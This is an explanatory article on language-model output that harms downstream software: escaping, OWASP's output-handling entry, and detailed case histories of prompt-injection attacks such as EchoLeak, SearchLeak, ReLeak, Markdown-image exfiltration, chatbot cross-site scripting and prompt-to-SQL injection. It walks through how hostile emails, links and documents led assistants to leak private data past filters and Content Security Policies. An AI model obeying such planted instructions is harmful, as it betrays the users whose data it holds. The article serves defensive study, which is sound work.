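# Language-model outputs that are harmless to people but dangerous to downstream software

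## How text that is safe to read can harm the software that receives it

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. In a chat window a person reads the output, but many products also pass it to other programs, such as a web browser that displays it, a database that runs it as a query, a command shell that executes it, or a second model that acts on it. Downstream software is any program that takes a model's output as its input. Text that is harmless for a person to read can make such a program disclose private data, delete records or run commands that its owner never authorised.

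Web developers have struggled for decades with the same weakness, user input that ends up running as a command. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts one such flaw, the injection of commands into a database, as a language-model problem when either a model writes the database query or untrusted content from a database becomes part of a model's prompt.

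### The path from model to interpreter

A model on its own only outputs text. It cannot open a file or query a database; an application has to pass the text to a program that can. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines a language-model system as a set of software components, including the model, a user interface, databases, and modules that process input and output. Such a system inherits the ordinary weaknesses of every component.

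Pedro and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, used a job-advert website to illustrate how a model's output reaches a database. A visitor asks a chatbot a question in plain English. The model turns the question into a query in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. The database runs the query, and the model writes an answer from the returned rows. The visitor sees only the answer, so anyone who judged the chatbot by its conversation would miss the query that the database ran.

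Security engineers describe such a path by its source and its sink. A source is a place where someone else's text can enter the model's input, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a point where a program interprets or acts on model output, and where the wrong text can do harm. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) described eight kinds of attack that run from source to sink through a model. The sinks include databases, browsers, file parsers, command tools and template engines, which fill in the blanks of a prepared page. They concluded that the model usually acts as a "mediation layer", carrying an attacker's influence to a component that already accepted text too readily, rather than creating the flaw itself. Their evidence is uneven. Earlier research or public reports document five of the attacks, while they constructed the other three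 by analogy and tested only one, in which a model makes a server send web requests of an attacker's choosing.

In a browser, interpreting text means rendering it, or turning markup such as Markdown or HTML into what appears on screen. Rendering may include fetching images from other servers, and attackers can use those fetches to send private data out.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is direct when the outsider types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives inside content that a user asked the model to read. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, explained the cause in the release candidate of its first list of language-model risks. Models do not keep instructions apart from external data because both reach them as natural language (OWASP, 2023).

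Prompt injection can turn a model into a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to delete her emails. The page's author can't log in to the mailbox, but can delete the emails through the assistant if it follows the instruction.

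### The surname O'Brien in several programs

Suppose a company uses a model to sort its post. A customer signs her complaint "O'Brien", and the model correctly extracts the surname. The application puts the name into a reply, where "Dear Ms O'Brien" is exactly what everyone wants. It also looks up her account, by pasting the name into a ready-made query:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

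SQL marks the beginning and end of a piece of text with apostrophes, so the database reads the surname O'Brien as the single letter O and tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. SQL has no such word, so the query fails and the company loses only a lookup. But the database treats whatever follows the apostrophe as part of the command, so a person who can choose that text can write commands to the database, which engineers call SQL injection.

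Escaping prevents injection by rewriting special characters so that the receiving program treats them as plain data. In SQL, the developer writes O'Brien as `'O''Brien'`, and the database reads the doubled apostrophe as one literal apostrophe. The method works as long as the developer applies it everywhere text enters a query, since a single omission makes injection possible again.

A parameterised query does not depend on anyone's memory. The application sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the name, so no character in the name can alter the command. The software vendor Respan (2026) explains in a guide to OWASP's list that such queries work because the database can distinguish a command from a value. However, a placeholder can stand only for a value, and on the job-advert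 site the model writes the whole query, so the developer has no fixed command to protect. The site needs other protection, such as restrictions on what the chatbot's database account may do.

Different programs need apostrophes handled differently. In the running text of a web page, an apostrophe has no special effect. Inside an HTML attribute (a setting attached to an element of the page), it ends the value early if apostrophes enclose that value, and the browser reads the rest of the name as further settings. Developers can prevent this by writing the apostrophe as `&#39;`, which the browser displays as a normal apostrophe. But if a developer did this before saving the name, the database would store `O&#39;Brien`, and printed letters would show the name that way.

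A shell, the program that runs typed commands, treats an apostrophe as the start of a quotation and takes everything up to the next apostrophe as part of it. Doubling the apostrophe, which works in SQL, silently changes the name here, because a shell joins `'O'` and `'Brien'` into OBrien. The HTML form, though safe in a browser, is even worse in a shell because it contains an ampersand, which ends a command when unquoted. The sound method is again to keep command and data apart. The application starts the program it needs directly and passes the name as a separate argument, without using a shell. Because of differences like these, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends encoding output to suit the place where it will end up.

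Output is harder to make safe when the software receiving it is another language model. An apostrophe won't harm the model, but a sentence that reads like an instruction may. Developers can escape an apostrophe in SQL by doubling it, but they have no similar way to turn a sentence into plain data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents in one stream. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 guidance finds no clean equivalent of a parameterised query for separating them.

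### Why a check for harmful content lets such text pass

Developers often screen model output for material that harms people, such as abuse or dangerous advice, by examining the text alone. This kind of check rightly passes the name "O'Brien". It also passes a command that deletes a database table, since that command is a good answer to a student's question about SQL. OWASP describes a chat feature that writes queries for a live database. If a user requests a query that deletes every table and nothing checks the result, the tables are deleted. The student and the database may receive exactly the same characters, so the danger depends on both the text and the software that interprets it, and a check of the text alone doesn't take the software into account.

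Text that is offensive to people can also be harmless to software. A database that stores a vile insult through a parameterised query treats it like any other string. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists harmful content and harm to software as separate problems in its catalogue of vulnerabilities. It describes a jailbreak as the search for a query that maximises the probability of an undesirable output that the safety filter lets through. Its description of insecure output handling includes no filter, only SQL that a database server executes and JavaScript that a web interface renders.

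A filter that looks for code as well as abuse may catch some dangerous output in a product that never needs to produce code. In a programming assistant, it would block the service that people pay for. In either product, it would have no reason to stop a surname such as O'Brien, even though the apostrophe can break a database query. A filter designed around which program receives the text, and where in a query or page the text will appear, would already do much of the work of escaping.

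### Where dangerous output comes from

Dangerous output can result from a hostile user, hostile content that the model reads, a tampered model or wrapper, or the model's own mistake.

A hostile user may use direct prompt injection or simply ask the model for what they want. Pedro and colleagues examined a chatbot whose database account could reach every table and run any type of statement. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's summary of the work, an outside visitor with no database access of their own could reach the data through the chatbot without knowing SQL, because the model wrote it.

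When an attack comes through hostile content, the user is innocent and often the victim. In OWASP's standard example, a tool summarises a web page containing hidden instructions, which cause the model to gather sensitive material from the user's conversation and send it to the attacker's server. Such content can also take effect later. In another of Pedro and colleagues' attacks, a record did nothing when it entered the database, but later led the chatbot to tell people looking for work that there were no vacancies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give a constructed example involving an agent, a model that can use tools to carry out a task. A forged web request writes false context into the agent's memory, and the damage occurs when the model retrieves it, perhaps much later.

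With tampering, the attack begins before anyone uses the product. The first public version of OWASP's risk list (2023) described an attacker who plants a backdoor in a copy of a freely available model and offers the copy to others. Respan notes that a backdoor can leave the model's behaviour unchanged until a specific trigger appears, so the model passes routine tests. An attacker can also tamper with the wrapper, the code that prepares the model's input and forwards its output. A malicious plugin can alter an answer after a sound model has produced it. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2026 guidance extends the concern to adapters, which are add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour.

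A model can produce dangerous output by mistake, without an attacker. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agents, includes a category for output that is structurally invalid, insecure or wrongly encoded for the system that receives it. The literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) counted 17 papers that reported injection flaws in code written by models. In one set of tests, GPT-3.5 omitted proper input checks in all six programs designed to test for such flaws. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so the result doesn't indicate how often current models err, but it shows that an ordinary request can produce dangerous output.

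Ms O'Brien's lookup doesn't fit neatly into any of these origins. The customer is honest, the model is sound and its answer is correct; the only error is in the application. Improving the model would not fix the lookup, because the model could avoid triggering the error only by misspelling her name.

### How OWASP classifies the problem

The first draft of OWASP's ten risks, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023), had entries for prompt injection, unauthorised code execution and "inadequate AI alignment", but none for output handling. OWASP added "Insecure Output Handling" in second place on 1 July 2023, and at the time defined it as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability".

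The later text of OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM02*, no longer describes the problem as a type of prompt injection. It defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation (removing or neutralising dangerous parts) and handling of model outputs before they pass to other components. This was an improvement because the earlier description excluded mistakes a model makes without an attacker's involvement, which can do the same damage to the same component.

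The definition covers a wide range of consequences. In a browser, the output can lead to cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another person's page, or to forged requests that a logged-in user's browser sends without the user's knowledge. On a server, it can trigger requests to addresses an attacker chooses, give users privileges they should not have, or run an attacker's code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the entry to two classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws: improper encoding or escaping of output, and the unsafe reconstruction of data objects from untrusted input. Both classes describe faults in conventional software, which matters in disputes over who is responsible for a failure.

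For its 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry "Improper Output Handling" and moved it to fifth place, as LLM05:2025. The definition stayed the same, but the list of typical failures grew from two, involving the shell and the browser, to five, with database queries, file paths and email templates added. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026, keeping the name and putting the entry last, as LLM10:2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now also covers terminals, where certain character sequences control the display, and renderers that fetch outside material automatically.

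The fall to tenth place does not show that output-handling failures have become rarer, because the list ranks risks only relative to one another. OWASP also changed its ranking method. It had previously relied only on a vote of practitioners, but in 2026 it gave that vote three-quarters of the weight and 7,714 recorded incidents the remaining quarter. Invicti, a security vendor, plausibly attributes the drop to the greater urgency of the other nine entries.

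OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, which is too much trust in the accuracy of a model's output. It is overreliance if Ms O'Brien misses a refund deadline because the company's chatbot gave her the wrong date, but improper output handling if her correctly spelled name breaks a query. The distinction has become less clear since OWASP replaced "Overreliance" with "Misinformation". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), that entry now covers false output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action as well as a human decision. Either category can therefore involve harm to software. For example, a payment program might pay a £500 refund because the model stated that amount when the company owed £50. Escaping the output would not have prevented this, because the figure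 is well-formed but wrong.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attacked seven models inside the same deliberately vulnerable application and found that susceptibility varied substantially between models, although the flaw was always in the application. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, argues for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and for enforceable controls on what AI systems can reach and do. How much should prevention depend on training the model, how much on designing the system around it, and is either enough alone?

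## Images and links in model answers that leaked private data

A browser can leak private data simply by displaying a chatbot's answer. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks since 2023 in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and they disclosed the latest on 3 December 2026.

### How an image address carries data out

Web addresses often contain data. When someone searches an online shop for blue socks, the browser requests an address such as `shop.example/search?q=blue+socks`, and the shop's server reads the search terms from it. Servers commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so whoever runs a server can read any data in them, even if the server has nothing to send back.

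A web page usually contains only the address of each image, and the browser requests the image while drawing the page, without asking the reader. Many chat products let a model format its answers in Markdown, which can include images. Suppose an answer includes an image from an attacker's server, and the model has written the user's login code into the image's address. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the code to the attacker. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. The image can be a single pixel, so the answer looks normal.

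A model would not write such an address unless someone's text told it to, so the attack normally begins with prompt injection. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An email assistant can hardly work without the first two, because it has to read its user's messages and those that strangers send, so the way to send data out is the easiest to remove.

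### Links and link previews

An ordinary link is less useful to an attacker than an image, because a person has to click it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) describes a demonstration attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used a link. Instructions hidden in a shared document made Copilot search for more emails and documents, then offer the user a link. Researchers used ASCII smuggling, which hides text in characters that the screen does not show, so the user could not see what the link contained. Clicking it could have sent an attacker the user's login codes for other services. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

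In some chat programs, a link can leak data without anyone clicking it. When a link appears in a workplace chat program such as Slack, the program's server often visits the address to collect a title and picture for a link preview, which it displays beneath the message. The server at that address can log the request, just as it can when a browser loads an image. If a company connects a model to its chat program, and an injected instruction leads the model to post a link with private data in the address, the preview can send the data out before anyone reads the message. Developers can prevent this by turning off previews for messages that a bot posts.

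A web page can give the browser a Content Security Policy, which limits the servers from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. A strict policy stops the browser from loading an image from an attacker's server. It has no effect on a link preview, because the chat program's server requests the linked page and the policy applies only to the browser.

### The first reports, in 2023

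Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*. Five days later, Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, drew attention to an attack by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko that needed no plugin. Samoilenko showed that a web page could add instructions to text that a visitor copied from it. The attack worked only if the visitor then pasted the text into ChatGPT, where the instructions could make the model put data from the conversation into the address of a single-pixel image. Samoilenko warned of "reckless copy-pasting" in the subtitle of his paper, also titled *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

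Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes an attack that didn't require the user to paste anything. Microsoft's chatbot could read web pages, so an attacker could put the instructions in a comment or an advertisement on a page whose owner was not involved. The chatbot's answer then included an image address containing the user's data, and the browser connected to that address automatically.

Microsoft fixed Bing Chat, and Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reports that Anthropic mitigated the same flaw in Claude while ChatGPT was still vulnerable. Google accepted a report about its Vertex AI platform 22 minutes after Rehberger submitted it on 30 August 2023. It judged the potential impact high but the likelihood low, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, and confirmed a fix on 19 October. OpenAI first told Rehberger that images in answers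 were a feature, but began to restrict them in December 2023. The day before he noticed the change, he demonstrated the attack live, and his server received details of a consenting victim's ChatGPT conversation. His Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* calls the fix imperfect but a step in the right direction.

Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes the same flaw in GitHub's programming assistant, where the private data was the user's code, and lists earlier cases in Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. Different companies had built these products on different models, which suggests that the common fault was in how the products displayed answers. GitHub changed the display to disable images from untrusted domains, so an injected instruction could no longer use an image to contact an attacker's server.

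A fix like GitHub's relies on an allow-list, which permits requests to listed destinations and refuses all others. It works only if the listed servers don't forward requests elsewhere. Microsoft's products later failed because listed servers did forward them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and can read the emails, chats and files that its user has permission to open. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending a single email. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim did not have to open, click or approve anything the attacker sent. Aim Labs published the flaw as EchoLeak in June, after Microsoft had rolled out a fix. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

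Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's material and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Aim Labs wrote its email to match questions employees often ask, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it. When Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed its instructions, picked out sensitive information from the rest of the input and wrote that information into an image address.

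*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study of how an email caused Microsoft Copilot to leak data despite several safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions in incoming content missed the email. Copilot also removed links and images that pointed to unapproved destinations, but the filter only covered Markdown's usual notation for them and missed a less common one. Finally, the page's Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from Microsoft Teams, and one Teams address would relay a request to an outside server.

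Willison describes that address as an open redirect, which sends the browser to another server, while Reddy and Gujral describe it as a proxy, which fetches the material itself. The second description fits better, because browsers also apply the policy to the server a redirect leads to. A proxy avoids the policy because the browser contacts only the permitted server.

The automatic leak required all three safeguards to fail. Only the classifier was specific to AI. The incomplete filter and the overly broad allow-list were mistakes web developers had been making for years, and Microsoft could correct them without changing the model. But those corrections would not stop Copilot from following instructions in another hostile email, and any new way to send data out would expose the same information again.

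Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM Scope Violation" for the way an outsider's email could direct the model to other material in its input. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, because it results from the mixing of instructions and data that makes any prompt injection possible.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity, and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation outside research.

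### SearchLeak

The security company Varonis found two later attacks on Copilot that began with a link. In the first, Reprompt, one click on the link made the consumer version of Copilot run a prompt the attacker had written. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that further commands then came from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the first prompt what data the attack would take. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

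The second, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Taler (2026) describes it as a chain of three weaknesses. The flaw was disclosed in June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it.

The chain started with the search page, which, like many search pages, read the question from its web address. With an ordinary search engine, someone who writes the link can only choose what the visitor searches for, but Copilot treated the words in the address as instructions and carried them out as soon as the victim clicked. Taler calls this parameter-to-prompt injection and considers it the only AI-specific part of the chain.

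The model was only partly at fault. The application had put a stranger's words in the place of the user's request, so training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved documents would not have covered these. The model might still have refused to put an email's contents into an image address, whoever asked. The application could also have waited for the user to confirm a question that had arrived in a link.

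The browser acted on the answer before Copilot had cleaned it. Copilot wrapped each answer in a code block, which makes a browser show markup as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, and requested the image as soon as it reached the address. That request had already sent the data by the time the wrapping took effect. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes happens first. Web developers have long known of such faults in code that cleans markup. Taler recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display.

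The last weakness was that the page's Content Security Policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search service, which has a feature that analyses an image at any address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, as the policy permitted, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server. Engineers call this server-side request forgery, because an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. It is an ordinary web flaw, and Taler notes that the type is more than a decade old. Varonis recommends that companies review every permitted domain for services that fetch addresses on request.

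Taler argues that each part of the chain was necessary. Without the injected prompt, an attacker could not have put an image into the answer. The cleaning step would have disabled the image if it had run in time, and the browser would have refused to load it without Bing's help. Microsoft could therefore have stopped this attack in two places with conventional web engineering, even if the model followed the instructions in the link. But the two web flaws alone gave an attacker no access to the mailbox. They became dangerous because Copilot could search private material and then write the markup an attacker specified.

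In its demonstration, Varonis took the title of an email, which can be sensitive because services often put security codes in their subject lines. The same method could have reached meeting notes and company files, since Copilot could search whatever its user could open. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its CVSS score was 6.5, a medium rating that reflects the need for a click. That requirement offered little protection, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and would have passed a domain check by a filter or a careful employee. According to The Next Web, Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it and had no evidence of malicious use.

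### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, renamed Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought its parent firm, described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each began with an email that the victim did not open. Copilot retrieved the email while handling an ordinary request, followed the instructions inside and sent data out by one of three routes. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date Microsoft closed each route.

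| Route out | Catalogue number | What contacted the attacker's server | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing, after a request from the user's browser | 15 November 2026 |
| A link in a file that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot ran | CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot's code interpreter | 17 September 2026 |

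Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the image route resembled SearchLeak's, except that SearchLeak had required a click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. That fix had evidently not stopped Copilot from leaking data through Bing. Microsoft closed the new route at least 87 days after learning of it.

The second route used Microsoft's background software instead of the user's browser. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services, and the file included a link that contained private data. The background software then followed the link without anyone clicking it, as happens with link previews. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the requests arrived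 between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the user never opened the file. Checking what Copilot displayed in the chat could not have prevented this.

In the third case, Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what the code can reach. Microsoft's documentation states that the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic, but the request succeeded, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes. Antipov reports that the flaw's CVSS severity score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that customers build with two other Microsoft tools can also use the code interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

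Cato's researchers used their own AI agents to find these routes. The agents wrote test cases and studied Copilot's refusals to adjust their next attempts. Copilot evidently resisted some of the attacks, but each refusal stopped only that attempt.

Faisal quotes the finders as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They argue that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in a gloomy assessment. The number of flaws that one team finds is also a poor measure of progress, especially when Copilot has gained new features and the team has gained automated help. But the evidence supports Cato on the narrower point that a hostile email can still direct Copilot, since an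 unread email was enough to do so in both 2025 and the summer of 2026.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

Researchers found and reported EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and the 2023 cases. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it targeted a product in commercial use, not that a criminal had used it on a company.

When Cato disclosed ReLeak, it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. Such a statement is stronger evidence when it comes from Microsoft, which operates Copilot and Bing and can search its own records for suspicious requests, than from an outside research team, which sees much less. Even Microsoft might find a theft hard to recognise, because in SearchLeak the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft's servers, and Aim Labs showed that EchoLeak could make Copilot omit the hostile email from its references. These statements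 are reasonable evidence against widespread abuse, but a few careful thefts could have gone unnoticed.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In all these cases, a model working with private data followed instructions written by an outsider. Its answer or code then gave another program an address to contact. Except for the link in the 2024 attack, which the user had to click, the program made the request automatically.

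Over time, the attacks required less action from the victim. In Samoilenko's attack, the victim had to paste hostile text into a chat, but in 2025 an employee using Copilot only had to ask a work question after the attacker's email had arrived. Attackers could also steal more data, because assistants that once had access to little more than the current conversation could now search mailboxes and shared files.

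The request itself often came from the vendor's servers instead of the user's browser, so a Content Security Policy did not apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found a weakness in ChatGPT similar to Microsoft's in September 2025, which OpenAI fixed in mid-December. When a user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, ChatGPT read a hostile email and sent private data out from OpenAI's servers before the user saw any answer. Radware's *ZombieAgent* rates a second version, which used images in the browser, as weaker because it was less reliable and easier to block. This suggests that the restrictions vendors had introduced since 2023 had made image attacks harder.

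OpenAI added successive checks on links, but they did not end the leaks. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a finding by the company Permiso Security that ChatGPT still automatically fetched images whose addresses came from a web page it had just summarised. ChatGPT also displayed the page's links as live links in its own answer, where a user could easily mistake an attacker's link for one that ChatGPT had recommended.

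## Model output that reached databases, shells, parsers and other agents

In most of the leaks from Copilot and ChatGPT, the receiving program only contacted an address. Other programs run the text they receive as commands or code, so an attacker who controls that text can take over an account, delete a database table or run programs on a company's server.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort such attacks into eight classes by the component where the damage occurs.

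| Component | What goes wrong there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs a script in the model's answer | Documented |
| Database | The database runs a harmful query that the model wrote | Documented |
| Template engine | The engine evaluates the model's text as template code | Documented |
| Command-running tool | The tool runs an extra command in the model's request | Documented |
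| Record lookup | The application returns a record without checking who asked | Documented |
| Agent memory | A forged web request stores false context, which the model later reads | Constructed |
| XML parser | The parser loads a private file that the model's document names | Constructed |
| Server-side fetching | The server requests an internal address that the model supplies | Constructed, then tested on a purpose-built application |

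The classification covers only traditional web application weaknesses, so it leaves out attacks through model-written code. It also has no class for terminals.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found only 41 that an attacker could not exploit without going through a language model. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. Another seven involved database queries, seven tools, four the display of output and three parsing. Of the 41, 21 were rated "critical". The sample leaves out closed products such as Copilot, and it counts flaws rather than attacks, so it doesn't show which kind does the most damage.

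Ma and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to repair the flaws. The agents' success rate was 10.8% lower on average than for conventional flaws. Many patches either fixed the flaw but broke a normal function, or preserved the function but left the flaw in place. That difficulty is understandable, because a product that answers questions by running model-written queries still has to run them after the repair.

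### Scripts in a web page

A web page can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs with the page's privileges. If a chat page inserts a model's answer into its HTML without escaping it, a script in the answer runs as though the site's developers had written it.

In late 2024 Johann Rehberger found a flaw in DeepSeek's chatbot that let a script in its answer run in the user's browser. He had asked for a list of the strings that testers use to look for this flaw, and his browser ran one of them instead of displaying it. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* explains that an attacker could have used the flaw against someone else through an uploaded document containing instructions that made the model write a script into its answer. The script could read the user's session token, a code that keeps a person logged in, and anyone who held the token could use the account. Rehberger's demonstration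 only displayed the token on screen, but he notes that sending it elsewhere would have been easy. DeepSeek fixed the flaw about a day after he reported it.

The standard fix is to escape the answer for HTML, so the browser shows tags as text. If answers need headings and tables, developers can't escape everything, so they use a sanitiser, a program that keeps a short list of harmless tags and removes the rest.

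Some chat products deliberately run model-written web pages so users can preview them. Developers usually do this on a separate domain, because browsers stop a script on one domain from reading data that belongs to another. It can be hard to say whether a script running in such a preview is a flaw. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has an entry for scripts that run on a separate DeepSeek domain, but marks it as disputed because some third parties consider the behaviour intended. A script on that domain is much less dangerous than one that can read the chat page's session token.

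Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the flaw that DeepSeek fixed in 2024 reappearing in the chatbot of the security company's own business bank. The chatbot could look up transactions and add payees. When the researchers asked it to add a payee whose name contained an HTML tag, the page treated the tag as markup. They then hid a script in an invoice, in white text on a white background. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the script ran inside the customer's banking session. Only the bank's additional login checks would then have prevented an attacker from taking the money.

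The researchers also sent the script in the reference text of two one-cent bank transfers, so that it could run when the customer asked for the month's transactions. Payment references can't contain the angle brackets that HTML tags need, but this did not protect the page, because a model can write characters that were not in its input. This demonstration was less complete than the one with the invoice, because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot.

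The bank's filters against malicious input blocked a familiar test string but missed a rarer one. The bank first classified the reported flaw as one that could affect only the person typing. Once it understood the problem, it began escaping the chatbot's answers, and the fix was in place less than three hours after the bank acknowledged the report.

### Database queries and record lookups

A database runs any valid query that the sending account has permission to run. In 2023, Pedro and colleagues introduced the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for attacks that make a model write a harmful query. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) reports their later tests on five open-source applications. Some attacks asked the chatbot directly to change data it was supposed to leave alone, and others planted instructions in a record that the chatbot would later read. The attacks succeeded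 in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long obsolete, so the result is weak evidence of how current models respond. It is more useful as evidence about the applications. One application's code rejected any query that would change data, which blocked the direct attack and the indirect attacks that needed to write to the database. Another application ran exactly one query per question, so an instruction in a retrieved record could not trigger a second query, though it could still corrupt the answer.

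A parameterised query offers no protection when the model writes the whole command, so the usual defence is to restrict the command before it runs. A filter can allow only statements that read data, and a second program can limit the query to the current user's records. If a customer asks for her email address and the model writes a query for everybody's, the second program rewrites it to search only her own row. The database account should have no more access than the chatbot needs, in case either check fails.

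Pedro and colleagues write that public reports of databases deleted in this way remain rare, and suggest that companies may not disclose the deletions. But official vulnerability records show that popular frameworks ran model-written queries with little filtering, including in tools that their developers assumed were read-only.

A lookup can leak data even when the query is harmless. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that took an order number from a customer's message and passed it to a lookup function. The function never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited the number of requests, so an outsider could try one number after another. Escaping would not have helped, because another customer's order number is valid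 data. The application has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in user, and it should not rely on the model to do this.

### Templates, program code and parsers

A template engine fills in a prepared text such as "Dear {{ name }}" by evaluating whatever is between the braces, which can be a calculation as well as a name. If an application uses a model's answer as the template itself, the engine evaluates any expression in the answer. In some engines, such an expression can run operating system commands on the server.

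Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, tested agents automatically for flaws, which had led to 23 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. They found a component that passed the model's response directly to the template engine Jinja2. The fix is similar to a parameterised query. The developer writes the template in advance and supplies the model's text as the value for a placeholder, so the engine inserts the text without evaluating it.

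Many applications run model-written code by design. Language models were poor at arithmetic, so frameworks such as LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on models, had the model write a short program and ran it to get the answer. The same method works for questions about spreadsheets. But a user who can influence the program can make the server run code of the user's choosing, which engineers call remote code execution.

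*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, a tool that looks for such flaws by searching a framework's source code for chains of function calls that start with something a developer would ordinarily use and end with a function that executes code. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. Thirteen received catalogue numbers, and six of those thirteen scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give the number catalogued as 11.

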